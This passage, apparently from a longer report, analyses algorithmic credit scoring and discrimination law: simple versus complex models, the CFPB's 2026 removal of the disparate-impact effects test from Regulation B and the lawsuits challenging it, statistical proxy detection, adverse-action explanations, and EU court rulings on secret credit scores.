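Removing inputs can still reduce a disparity. Elzayn and colleagues substantially reduced the racial gap in their simulated tax audits by removing six inputs. Upstart's monitors also removed inputs, but they chose them by testing whole combinations rather than by deleting those an explanation had flagged. An explanation may help show where to look for an alternative model, but the model must be retrained to find out whether the disparity shrinks.

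### Should regulators require simple models?

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) argue against allowing only models that people can read, which a regulator might do to avoid the need for explanations. They consider simple rules that give the same score to people with different records. They assume that the disadvantaged group has weaker records on average, but that people with the same record are equally likely to succeed whichever group they belong to. Under these conditions, they prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and more favourable to the disadvantaged group.

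Suppose a simple rule gives 200 applicants the same score. Some have strong records and repay 90% of the time, while the others have weak records and repay 50% of the time. Group A has 80 strong applicants and 20 weak ones, and group B has 40 strong and 60 weak. The lender can make 80 loans and has three options:

| How the lender chooses | Loans to group B | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|
| At random, since all scores are equal | 40 | 59 |
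| Group B's strong applicants first, then at random | 55 | 64 |
| At random among all strong applicants | 27 | 72 |

The second option improves on the first in both respects, as the theorem implies, but it uses group membership, which lending law generally forbids when the group is a race. The third option ignores group membership and is the most accurate, but gives group B the fewest loans. The theorem therefore shows that simplicity can reduce both accuracy and equity. It does not show that a lender who replaces a simple rule with a complex one will treat a disadvantaged group better, or that the improved rule would be lawful.

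Their second result, which is more troubling for simple rules, is that simplification creates a motive to discriminate. In the example, 82% of group A would repay and only 66% of group B, so a lender that sees only the simple score can profit by favouring group A. Group membership would add no information if the lender could see the full records. The law forbids the lender to use group membership directly, but a proxy could serve the same purpose.

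Blattner, Nelson and Spiess compare a rule requiring simple models with other kinds of oversight in *Unpacking the Black Box*, first issued in 2021. In their theory, a lender and a regulator have somewhat different aims, and the regulator can learn only a limited amount about a complex model. They find that allowing only fully transparent models is inefficient if complex ones predict well enough and the two sides' aims are close enough. The kind of explanation the regulator asks for also matters. A general explanation might show that missed payments have the largest effect on scores, but that doesn't explain a gap between two groups if missed payments affect both equally. A targeted explanation shows what drives the gap, even if it has little effect on the average score.

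When they applied this to consumer lending data, complex models under targeted oversight did better than simple transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator. In the FinRegLab tests, however, removing flagged inputs achieved little. The two results can be reconciled if lenders respond to oversight by redesigning the whole model instead of deleting a few inputs from a finished one.

Rudin, who wants readable models in place of COMPAS, would dispute the assumption that complex models predict much better. She and her colleagues entered a readable model in a 2018 contest run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, and reported that it predicted default on home-equity credit as accurately as neural networks. But the contest used one modest dataset, and Upstart's model appears to use more than a thousand inputs. The monitors' published results do not show how a readable model would have performed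 on Upstart's loans, because every alternative they describe is the same type of model as Upstart's.

Regulators could require lenders to include a readable model in every search for alternatives and to report its accuracy and impact ratios, though this evidence does not justify requiring simple models everywhere. A lender would have little reason to keep a complex model that performed no better than the readable one, and if the readable model did worse, the regulator would know how much performance would be lost by using it on that lender's loans. Regulators would still need targeted oversight of lenders that kept complex models. That oversight depends on the kind of access Upstart granted by contract, which ended with the final report.

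## Regulation B: US credit law with and without the effects test

Upstart's monitors were working under Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, when they looked for a less discriminatory model. The regulation then recognized disparate-impact claims under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test effective 21 July 2026. A lender whose model produces an unjustified racial disparity may still break state law and, if the loans are mortgages, the federal Fair Housing Act. Under Regulation B, an auditor now has to ask whether the lender deliberately used a neutral input as a stand-in for race.

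### From a footnote to a final rule

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, age and other characteristics two years later. The Act forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on these grounds and does not mention effects. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, added the effects test in a 1977 footnote. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Federal Reserve relied entirely on committee reports. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee had told courts and agencies that they could consider "the effects of a creditor's practices" as well as the creditor's motives, and had named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides.

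The test lasted almost fifty years. The Justice Department and seven other agencies endorsed it in 1994, and the bureau kept the test when it took over the regulation in 2011. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The bureau stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement before it changed the regulation, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

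The bureau proposed the change in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal without substantive changes and published the final rule on 22 April 2026. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. An official comment keeps one exception, for neutral criteria that function as proxies and were "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

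### Two readings of the same statute

The bureau argues mainly from the statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and reading it that way fits the law's purpose. Title VII forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no similar phrase. The bureau also points to the federal law on age discrimination at work. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, a plurality found that the clause in that law that refers to effects allows disparate-impact claims, while the justices who discussed the neighbouring clause, which simply forbids discrimination because of age, agreed that it does not.

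The critics reply that Congress wrote the credit statute soon after *Griggs* and borrowed that decision's phrase "on the basis of". This is weak evidence, because *Griggs* also used "because of", with no apparent difference in meaning. A better argument comes from another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which covers mortgages. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and does not mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court treated it as allowing disparate-impact claims.

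The bureau answers that section 805 also contains an exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which nobody would need if the law reached only intentional discrimination. The exemptions in the credit statute, by contrast, allow what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a statistically sound scoring system. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on an exemption that Congress added well after it first enacted section 805, as the bureau acknowledges in a footnote.

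Critics also cite the rule on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional and so implies that some violations are unintentional. The bureau thinks the phrase may refer to degrees of intent. A simpler answer is that a lender can break the Act by accident in other ways, such as failing to tell a rejected applicant the reasons, so the phrase would serve a purpose even if the Act did not cover disparate impact.

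The history favours the critics more clearly. Besides the committee reports, they cite failed bills from 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that it "strains credulity" to suppose that regulators and judges misread the Act for 50 years. But the judicial record is thin. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found, with little analysis, that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and two more have assumed that it does without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds.

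A judge who starts from the statute's text could easily agree with the bureau, but one who gives weight to what Congress said it was doing probably would not. Neither has to defer to the regulation, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. The CFPB accepts that courts are the "ultimate arbiters" on this question.

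The bureau's reasoning could also affect loans made before July 2026. The bureau maintains that the Act never allowed disparate-impact claims, so a court that agreed would have no reason to allow one over an older loan. If the courts reject the bureau's reading, lenders will still have some protection for the time the rule was in force. The Act gives a defence to anyone who followed an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds it invalid.

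### Two lawsuits

Opponents of the rule have sued twice. The first case began in the federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The plaintiffs are the National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, and two advocacy organizations represent them. Mayer Brown (2026) describes the two companies as providers of statistical analysis, software and other help with fair-lending compliance. The companies presumably stand to lose business if lenders stop testing for disparities, which could help them show that the rule injures them.

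The plaintiffs argue that the bureau misread the Act and broke the procedures for making rules. According to NCLC, they complain of a 32-day comment period, an inadequate analysis of costs and benefits, and the lack of a review panel for small businesses. The bureau considers the number of detailed comments proof that people had enough time to respond. The plaintiffs also contend that the bureau's acting director held office unlawfully, which would invalidate the whole rule whatever the Act means. If they won only on procedure, the bureau could try again to issue the rule, and the dispute over the Act would remain open.

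The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their lawyers are from the National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, which had helped negotiate the Upstart monitoring. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026, and the first suit does not ask for a temporary block, so the rule is in force.

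### What agencies can change

Other agencies have taken similar steps. On 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit statute against many nonbank lenders, announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims. It had brought them under the credit statute and under Section 5 of its founding act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, but now maintains that it had no power to do so under either law. The FTC will still pursue disparate treatment in lending. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) groups the policy with similar moves by the bureau, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and the Justice Department. The main regulator of national banks has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant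 Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

In employment, the EEOC is preparing to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review in October. The withdrawal would not change the three-step test in Title VII.

How much an agency can take away depends on where the disparate-impact claim comes from:

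| Area | Basis for the claim | Federal retreat | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The text of Title VII since 1991 | The EEOC told staff to close its investigations and plans to withdraw the guidelines | Private suits, state law |
| Housing and mortgages | The Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation | Private suits, state law |
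| Other credit, such as personal, car and student loans | Regulation B and a few appeals-court decisions | The bureau removed the effects test, and the FTC ended its own claims | State law, and federal suits if courts reject the bureau's reading |

In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states stressed in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that "neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress". This is a good answer in hiring and housing, but it does not settle the matter for other credit, where the two sides disagree about what the law passed by Congress means. The attorneys general have a stronger argument that federal agencies cannot change state law by executive order or memorandum. Their guidance creates no new rights, but they use it to tell lenders that their 14 offices intend to keep enforcing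 existing ones.

State protection is uneven. NCLC finds that every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, but says only that these statutes "may" allow disparate-impact claims, through regulations or court decisions. It describes the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Someone who applies for a personal loan in a state that requires proof of intent may have no claim over a disparity.

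Large lenders operate in many states and also make mortgages, so they have reason to keep testing. For this reason, one commenter quoted in the final rule expected banks to change their compliance programmes very little. A company that makes only personal loans in states with weaker laws could more easily stop testing.

### What the auditor now has to show

Under the effects test, an auditor could begin with approval rates, as Upstart's monitors did, and did not need evidence of the lender's intent. Under the new comment, someone must identify a neutral input that works as a proxy and show that the lender chose or used it in order to treat a group differently.

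The Upstart audit would therefore lead to a different result. The monitors found a disparity and an alternative model, which were the start of a disparate-impact case. But the inputs added little to predictions of race, which suggests a claim of proxy discrimination would fail unless the company's records revealed a motive.

The word "advantaging" in the comment creates a different risk for lenders. If a lender drops an input because this raises approvals for Black applicants, a rejected white applicant might argue that the lender designed its criteria to favour Black applicants. That argument should be hard to win if the remaining inputs are ordinary financial ones and none is a proxy for race. But the bureau clearly dislikes this kind of adjustment. In the final rule, it warns that disparate-impact liability encourages lenders to balance outcomes by race, and it treats this as a constitutional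 problem.

Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to test their own compliance. The bureau declined because the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Others asked it to declare that a statistical imbalance alone cannot prove disparate treatment, and the bureau left this to the courts. A disparity can therefore still serve as evidence of intent, though it is unclear how much weight courts will give it.

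### Measuring proxy use in a linear model

Whether an input functions as a proxy is at least partly a statistical question. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson proposed a definition in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, a 2018 paper. A linear model multiplies each input Xᵢ by a weight βᵢ and adds the results to get a prediction Ŷ. A component P is any part of that sum:

P = Σ αᵢβᵢXᵢ, where each αᵢ is between 0 and 1

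A component can be one input's whole contribution, a fraction of it, or several contributions together. The model uses a proxy for a protected characteristic Z if some component has both a high association with Z and a high influence on the prediction:

association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z))

influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

Association is the squared correlation between the component and the characteristic. It runs from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. Influence is how much the component varies between people relative to how much the prediction varies. The definition requires both because an input that closely tracks race barely affects the prediction if its weight is almost zero, and an influential input with no relation to race is not a proxy for it.

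Suppose a lender calculates risk as 6 × missed payments + 3 × college default rate + 3 × postcode default rate. For simplicity, assume the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and each have a variance of 1, so the variance of the prediction is 36 + 9 + 9 = 54. The inputs' correlations with being Black are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, respectively.

| Component | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|
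| Missed payments | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| College default rate | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Postcode default rate | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| College and postcode together | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If the auditor sets the thresholds at 0.4 for association and 0.1 for influence, college and postcode together count as a proxy, although no single input does. Testing inputs one at a time, as Upstart's monitors did, would miss this combined proxy. The number of possible components is infinite, but Yeom and colleagues show that searching them is a standard optimization problem that a computer can solve efficiently. The auditor can also exempt an input that the lender has a good business reason to use.

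Readable models have an advantage here because the auditor can take apart a weighted sum, or a sum of one-variable curves, and test every combination of its terms. A complex model has no such list of terms. An auditor could test a surrogate instead, but the lender could reply that the proxy exists only in the surrogate.

The auditor has to use judgement to set the thresholds, since neither the regulation nor any court has done so. The definition also leaves out why an input predicts default. A college's default rate might predict an applicant's default because the college's graduates earn little, or because the rate separates Black applicants from white ones. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor could check whether the input still predicts repayment among applicants of the same race, much as Upstart's monitors did with age.

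A court might infer intent from a lender's decision to keep an input that predicts nothing within either group, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason to keep it. But the lender may never have run the test. Even a lender that knew about the association could reply, citing *Feeney*, that awareness of a disparity is not intent. To prove intent, a plaintiff would probably need emails or design documents from when the lender chose its inputs.

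### Where the weight goes when a lender drops race

Lenders may not use race as an input. When a developer removes race from a model, training may shift some of the weight on race to inputs correlated with it, even though the resulting model can look neutral.

Suppose that in a lender's past data, the chance of default is 5%, plus 2 percentage points for people who attended a college with a high default rate, plus 5 points for Black borrowers. The 5 points might reflect differences the lender does not record, such as family wealth. Black borrowers make up 60% of those who attended high-default colleges and 20% of the rest.

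The lender now fits a model that sees only the type of college. Its best prediction for people from the other colleges is 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6%. For people from high-default colleges it is 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 10%. The weight on college is now 4 points instead of 2:

new weight = 2 + 5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 4

Anyone can read this model, but not tell from it that half of the weight on college comes from race. To find that out, the auditor would have to refit it with race included. If each type of college accounts for half of the borrowers, 75% of Black borrowers and 33% of the others went to a high-default college. The model rates Black borrowers as 1.7 points riskier on average. With the original weight of 2, the gap would be 0.8 points.

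A 2011 paper by Pope and Sydnor, *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposes a remedy in which the developer trains the model with race included, so that the other inputs don't gain weight as proxies for race. The model then makes every prediction as if the person had the average value for race, so two people with the same record get the same score whatever their race. In the example, everybody from a high-default college would have a predicted default risk of 9%, and everybody else 7%.

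A lender might still hesitate to use this method. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking applicants about race, so the developer would have to train the model on estimates of race. An opponent could also call the use of race in training disparate treatment, even though the finished model ignores each applicant's race. Leaving race out of training carries less legal risk but can give proxies for race more weight.

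### Testing inputs or testing outcomes

In *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), Gillis and Spiess examined how much one can learn from a model's inputs. They took applications from a well-known set of Boston mortgage data and simulated which borrowers would default. They then trained models to predict default, as a lender setting interest rates might, and compared the predicted risks across racial groups.

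When Gillis and Spiess removed race from the inputs, the gap between the groups hardly changed. Much of the gap remained even when they also removed the ten inputs most correlated with race. A mortgage application contains dozens of facts about a person, and the remaining inputs contained much of the same information as the ones removed.

To test whether reading a model would help, they also drew repeated random samples from the same population and fitted to each a type of regression that keeps only the most useful inputs. The inputs kept were quite different from one sample to the next, although the overall pattern of predicted risk was similar. An auditor who saw one of these models might object to an input that an equally good model left out. The absence of a suspicious input would be just as uninformative, because the model could have picked up the same information from other inputs.

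Gillis developed the argument in *The Input Fallacy*, a 2022 article that considers several ways of regulating inputs. A regulator might ban protected characteristics, ban their proxies as well, allow only inputs from an approved list, or require a statistical correction like Pope and Sydnor's. Gillis argues that none of these reliably prevents disparities and that some make predictions less accurate, which can hurt safe borrowers whom a model with more inputs would identify. Gillis proposes that regulators instead run lenders' pricing rules on a common set of borrowers and compare the prices that different groups receive. The borrowers need to be the same for every lender because the size of a disparity depends on who applies as well as on the rule, as the earlier simulation showed.

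The evidence supports Gillis's claim that inspecting inputs cannot replace testing outcomes. A model whose inputs look acceptable can still produce a large disparity, as the Upstart audit also found. The simulations used one set of mortgage applications and simulated defaults, so the size of the gap could differ for other loans. The conclusion does not depend on its exact size, though, because it requires only that many inputs share information about race.

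Gillis argues that outcomes matter even for disparate treatment, because nobody can tell from the inputs alone whether a complex model is in effect using race. The 2026 rule makes this harder to put into practice because its new comment also requires intention. A price comparison may show that a model behaves as though it used race, but how the lender chose the inputs may be better evidence of intention. Mortgages, the loans Gillis and Spiess studied, are largely an exception, because the Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on outcomes.

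### Specific reasons for a rejection

The Act also gives rejected applicants a right to learn why. A lender must notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application and must either state the specific reasons for a rejection or explain how to request them. Under Regulation B, the lender must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. NCLC confirms that the April rule left the section on these notices unchanged. The bureau said in a 2022 circular that a complex model does not excuse a vague notice. A circular is only guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the statute, so the bureau could not abolish it by changing the regulation.

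The reasons are easy to find when the model is a weighted sum. One method the bureau's official commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. Suppose the lender with three inputs rejects a woman who is half a unit above average on missed payments, two units above on her college's default rate and one unit above on her postcode's. These add 3, 6 and 3 points to her risk. The main reason for the rejection is her college's default rate, and the notice has to include it.

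A lender with an opaque model needs software to work out the reasons for a decision. In FinRegLab's tests, even good tools named different inputs for the same decision, so two honest lenders using the same model could send the same applicant notices with different reasons.

According to the official commentary, even an accurate notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The woman would learn that her college's default rate mattered, but not how much or why a lender should judge her by whether other students repaid their loans. She also could not tell from her own notice whether Black applicants receive this reason more often than white applicants, though a regulator could find out by collecting thousands of notices and comparing the reasons by group.

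In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas call models with this problem "nonintuitive", meaning that people can follow their rules but cannot make sense of them. They distinguish these from "inscrutable" models, whose rules people cannot follow. Machine learning often produces nonintuitive models because it looks for patterns that people would not think of. Using an interpretable model solves only the problem of inscrutability. For example, people could read a rule that lowered the scores of those who apply for loans late at night and still not know whether it reflected financial trouble, shift work or a chance pattern in the data.

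Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually want an explanation to judge whether a decision was justified, and that describing the rule may not be enough for this. They recommend that developers document how they built the model, including what they chose to predict, which data they used, which alternatives they considered and why they accepted the result. These records would be useful under either version of Regulation B. A lender could use them to justify an input under an effects test, and a plaintiff who has to prove intent could look in them for evidence of the lender's motive. Companies might write more guardedly if they expected plaintiffs to read the records.

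### Massachusetts and the college default rate

A state regulator can challenge a lender's use of a specific variable. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced that Earnest, a student-loan company, would pay $2.5 million to resolve allegations about its lending. One allegation concerned a model for deciding on refinancing applications, in which Earnest had used the cohort default rate, a federal measure of how many of a college's former students default on their loans. Campbell alleged that using this variable led to worse approval rates and loan terms for Black and Hispanic applicants.

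The variable is easy to understand and has some connection with repayment. But a lender that uses it judges applicants by what other people from their college did, even when the lender can see the applicants' own income and debts. The variable also resembles the education data that led to the monitoring of Upstart.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, had not properly tested its models for unfair disparities, and had given rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. The immigration allegation concerned a fixed rule that anyone could read, so the case was not only about machine learning. Earnest agreed to set up a system for overseeing and testing its models and to report to the attorney general on its compliance. No court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement does not establish that using the default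 rate was unlawful.

The Earnest case does show that inspecting a model's inputs can be useful despite Gillis's criticism. Removing a single variable may do little to close a gap, but a regulator can still object to a variable that contributes to the gap and is poorly justified. The attorney general relied on the state's consumer-protection law and did not have to show that Earnest chose the variable to disadvantage Black applicants. Under the new Regulation B, a federal claim about the same variable would depend on proof of that intent.

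Federal law may still matter to cases like this one. If the courts accepted the bureau's reading, a state claim that borrows its definition of discrimination from the federal credit statute would be weaker, but one based on the state's own discrimination law would not. A state investigation also avoids some of the difficulties private plaintiffs face. An attorney general can demand a lender's records before suing and so learn which variables a model uses, whereas a rejected applicant usually has only the notice, and Earnest's notices were allegedly wrong.

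## European courts on secret scoring systems

A rejected borrower in the European Union does not have to prove that the lender meant to discriminate. EU law also entitles people to an explanation when a computer makes an important decision about them, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has applied that right to secret credit scores in two recent judgments. An explanation that satisfies a court may still do little to prove discrimination, because the right to an explanation belongs to individuals and discrimination law relies on comparisons between groups.

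### The European test for indirect discrimination

EU directives forbid both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Unlike disparate treatment in the US, it does not require intent. Indirect discrimination, which corresponds to disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic "at a particular disadvantage", unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary".

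Suppose a phone company refuses contracts to people who have lived at their address for less than two years, and this excludes more applicants from ethnic minorities than others. Avoiding unpaid bills is a legitimate aim. The rule is appropriate if recent movers leave more bills unpaid. It is necessary only if a less harmful measure, such as asking recent movers for a deposit, would not work as well.

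EU directives on race and sex discrimination cover employment as well as services such as credit and phone contracts. For age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, EU directives cover only employment, although some member states' laws go further.

In Europe, a claimant first has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The burden then shifts to the defendant, who must disprove the discrimination or justify the rule. To justify it, the defendant has to show that the rule is necessary, which it can't do if a less harmful rule would serve the same purpose. In the US, the plaintiff must produce a less discriminatory alternative.

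*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) concludes that European claimants also find it easier to start a case, partly because EU law does not require them to isolate the specific practice that causes a disparity, as US law does. The claimant still has to point to some rule or practice, but a credit score can probably count as one. Kirat and colleagues add that the CJEU's case law is mostly about equal pay for men and women and relatively little of it concerns race, so there is not much precedent for a claim about an algorithm's effect on ethnic minorities.

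EU law has no four-fifths rule either. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), British workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The impact ratio was 0.89. The CJEU thought the gap did not look large enough on its face, but said a smaller one might be enough if it persisted for a long time. *CHEZ* (2015) concerned electricity meters that a company had hung out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The court held that a "particular" disadvantage need not be an especially serious one.

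British law uses much the same test. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) report in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that UK courts have deliberately avoided numerical thresholds and decide whether a disparity matters on the facts of each case. An auditor therefore cannot promise a European client that its model passes. But developers also have no fixed ratio to aim for, which removes the temptation that Raghavan and Kim criticize in the US.

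### When nobody can explain the disparity

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), candidates from ethnic minorities passed a civil-service promotion test at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could say why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the disparity. The employer could still defeat an individual's claim by showing that something else caused the failure, such as a lack of preparation. Under this approach, to establish the disadvantage, someone who challenges an opaque score needs each group's pass rates but does not need to examine the model.

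Secrecy can count against the defendant. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish union showed that a company paid men 6.85% more than women on average, but employees could not tell how the company set individual pay. The CJEU held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and a worker shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. A scoring system that nobody outside the company understands seems closely analogous, although the Court has not applied the rule to one.

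The union in *Danfoss* had pay figures for both sexes. A rejected applicant usually has no comparable data, and the CJEU offers only limited help in getting it. In *Meister* (2012), a company had twice declined to interview a software developer, who wanted to know whom it had hired instead. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could treat the company's refusal to give any information as one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination.

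### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

Data-protection law gives applicants another way to get information. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone. When they do make such decisions, the person affected is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the CJEU had its first chance to interpret Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores.

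A lender turned down the claimant in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its methods but refused to disclose the factors or their weights because they were trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. But the customers could not have explained the score because they did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. If the lender alone had made a decision, nobody would have had both the duty to explain it and the information to do so.

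The Court closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Unlike Judge Lin, who treated Workday as its customers' agent, the CJEU relied on the score's practical influence and did not need to find that anyone had delegated a task.

A company like SCHUFA may therefore produce such scores only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A national law that authorizes scoring must include safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include measures to prevent discriminatory effects. It took this requirement from a passage in the GDPR's preamble that mentions ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other characteristics, but not sex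 or age.

The ruling depends on how much the recipient relies on the score. A bank whose staff sometimes lend to people with low scores could argue that the score does not determine its decisions. To rebut that, someone would need to know how often the bank departs from the score, and only the bank has that information. New York employers can use much the same argument to avoid publishing a bias audit.

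### A ten-euro phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU specified what an explanation of an automated assessment must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and in 2019 a federal court agreed that it had not done so. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data, but the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit.

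Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more after the 2019 decision, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce it because it considered the explanation sufficient. CK went to court again. The judge appointed an expert, who thought she needed at least:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency had given her on each factor;
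- the ranges within which different people receive the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's score. Without other people's results, she could not check whether the agency had described its real method.

The CJEU agreed that she had a right to an explanation, but it defined its content differently. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement, because an ordinary person could not use either to contest the result. The system's complexity does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data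 would have changed the outcome.

An auditor would usually prefer the formula to a plain-language summary, because only the formula would let them recalculate the scores of thousands of people. When the model is interpretable, the same document can serve both customers and auditors. A scoring rule with eight conditions is a formula that most customers could follow, so a company that used one could probably comply by handing it over, and an auditor could then test it. The Court rejected only the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", so a simple formula may be acceptable.

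The words "actually applied" also limit how a company can use a surrogate. If Dun & Bradstreet trained a simple model to imitate its score and used that model to explain the score to CK, the explanation would be accurate only if the surrogate treated her case as the real system did. Before relying on the surrogate, the company should at least check that both models give her the same result, and that they still agree when her data is changed in the ways it describes to her.

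### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. The authority or court may give the claimant all of the material, some of it or, presumably, only a basic explanation.

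This arrangement lets a judge discover that a company has misdescribed its method even if the claimant never sees the proof. It also lets a court hold the year's worth of scores that CK's expert requested. If the list included each person's sex and date of birth, a statistician could quickly calculate approval rates for women and men. But the judge would have the list in order to decide what CK may see and whether the explanation she received is accurate. It is unclear whether CK could use it for a discrimination claim, and she would have to persuade the judge that such a claim required disclosing other people's data.

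### From one person's explanation to a claim about a group

A single explanation can be enough to raise a claim of direct discrimination. The expert's list suggests that sex may have been among the agency's inputs. If CK learned that a man with the same record would have received the contract, she would have strong evidence of direct discrimination, whatever the company's intentions.

Indirect discrimination is harder to infer. Suppose CK learns that her postcode cost her 12 points and that she would have passed in another district. As with a rejection notice under Regulation B, she cannot tell whether the rule affects ethnic minorities more than others. Suppose that 30% of minority applicants live in postcodes that lose 12 points, compared with 10% of other applicants, and that in both groups a quarter of the people in those postcodes would pass without the deduction but fail with it. The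 rule then causes these refusals:

minority applicants: 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%

other applicants: 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%

The rule excludes minority applicants three times as often, but none of the figures in the calculation would appear in an explanation written for one customer.

The company can also choose which explanation to give. If CK was 8 points short, moving to another postcode would have been enough, but so might closing a credit account worth 9 points. The company could tell her about the account and never mention how much the postcode counted. But the CJEU requires that she be able to understand which of her data the company used, so she should at least learn that it used her address.

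An auditor could partly solve this problem by pooling the data and scores that customers can request under the GDPR, then fitting a global surrogate to several thousand responses. German campaigners tried something similar in 2018, when they asked people to donate their SCHUFA reports. Volunteers are probably not typical, since people who want to complain about a refusal have more reason to take part. Their average scores would therefore be poor evidence of a disparity. Their data could still help an auditor learn the scoring rule, because if a score depends only on its recorded inputs, two people with the same inputs get the same score whether or not they volunteer.

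The auditor could then apply the surrogate to a representative survey of the population and estimate how many people in each group would fail. This method has an advantage over the audits of COMPAS, which lacked much of the questionnaire, because each volunteer is entitled to all the personal data that the company used. The survey would need to include the same inputs as the score, and the estimate for each group would be only as good as the surrogate's fidelity for that group.

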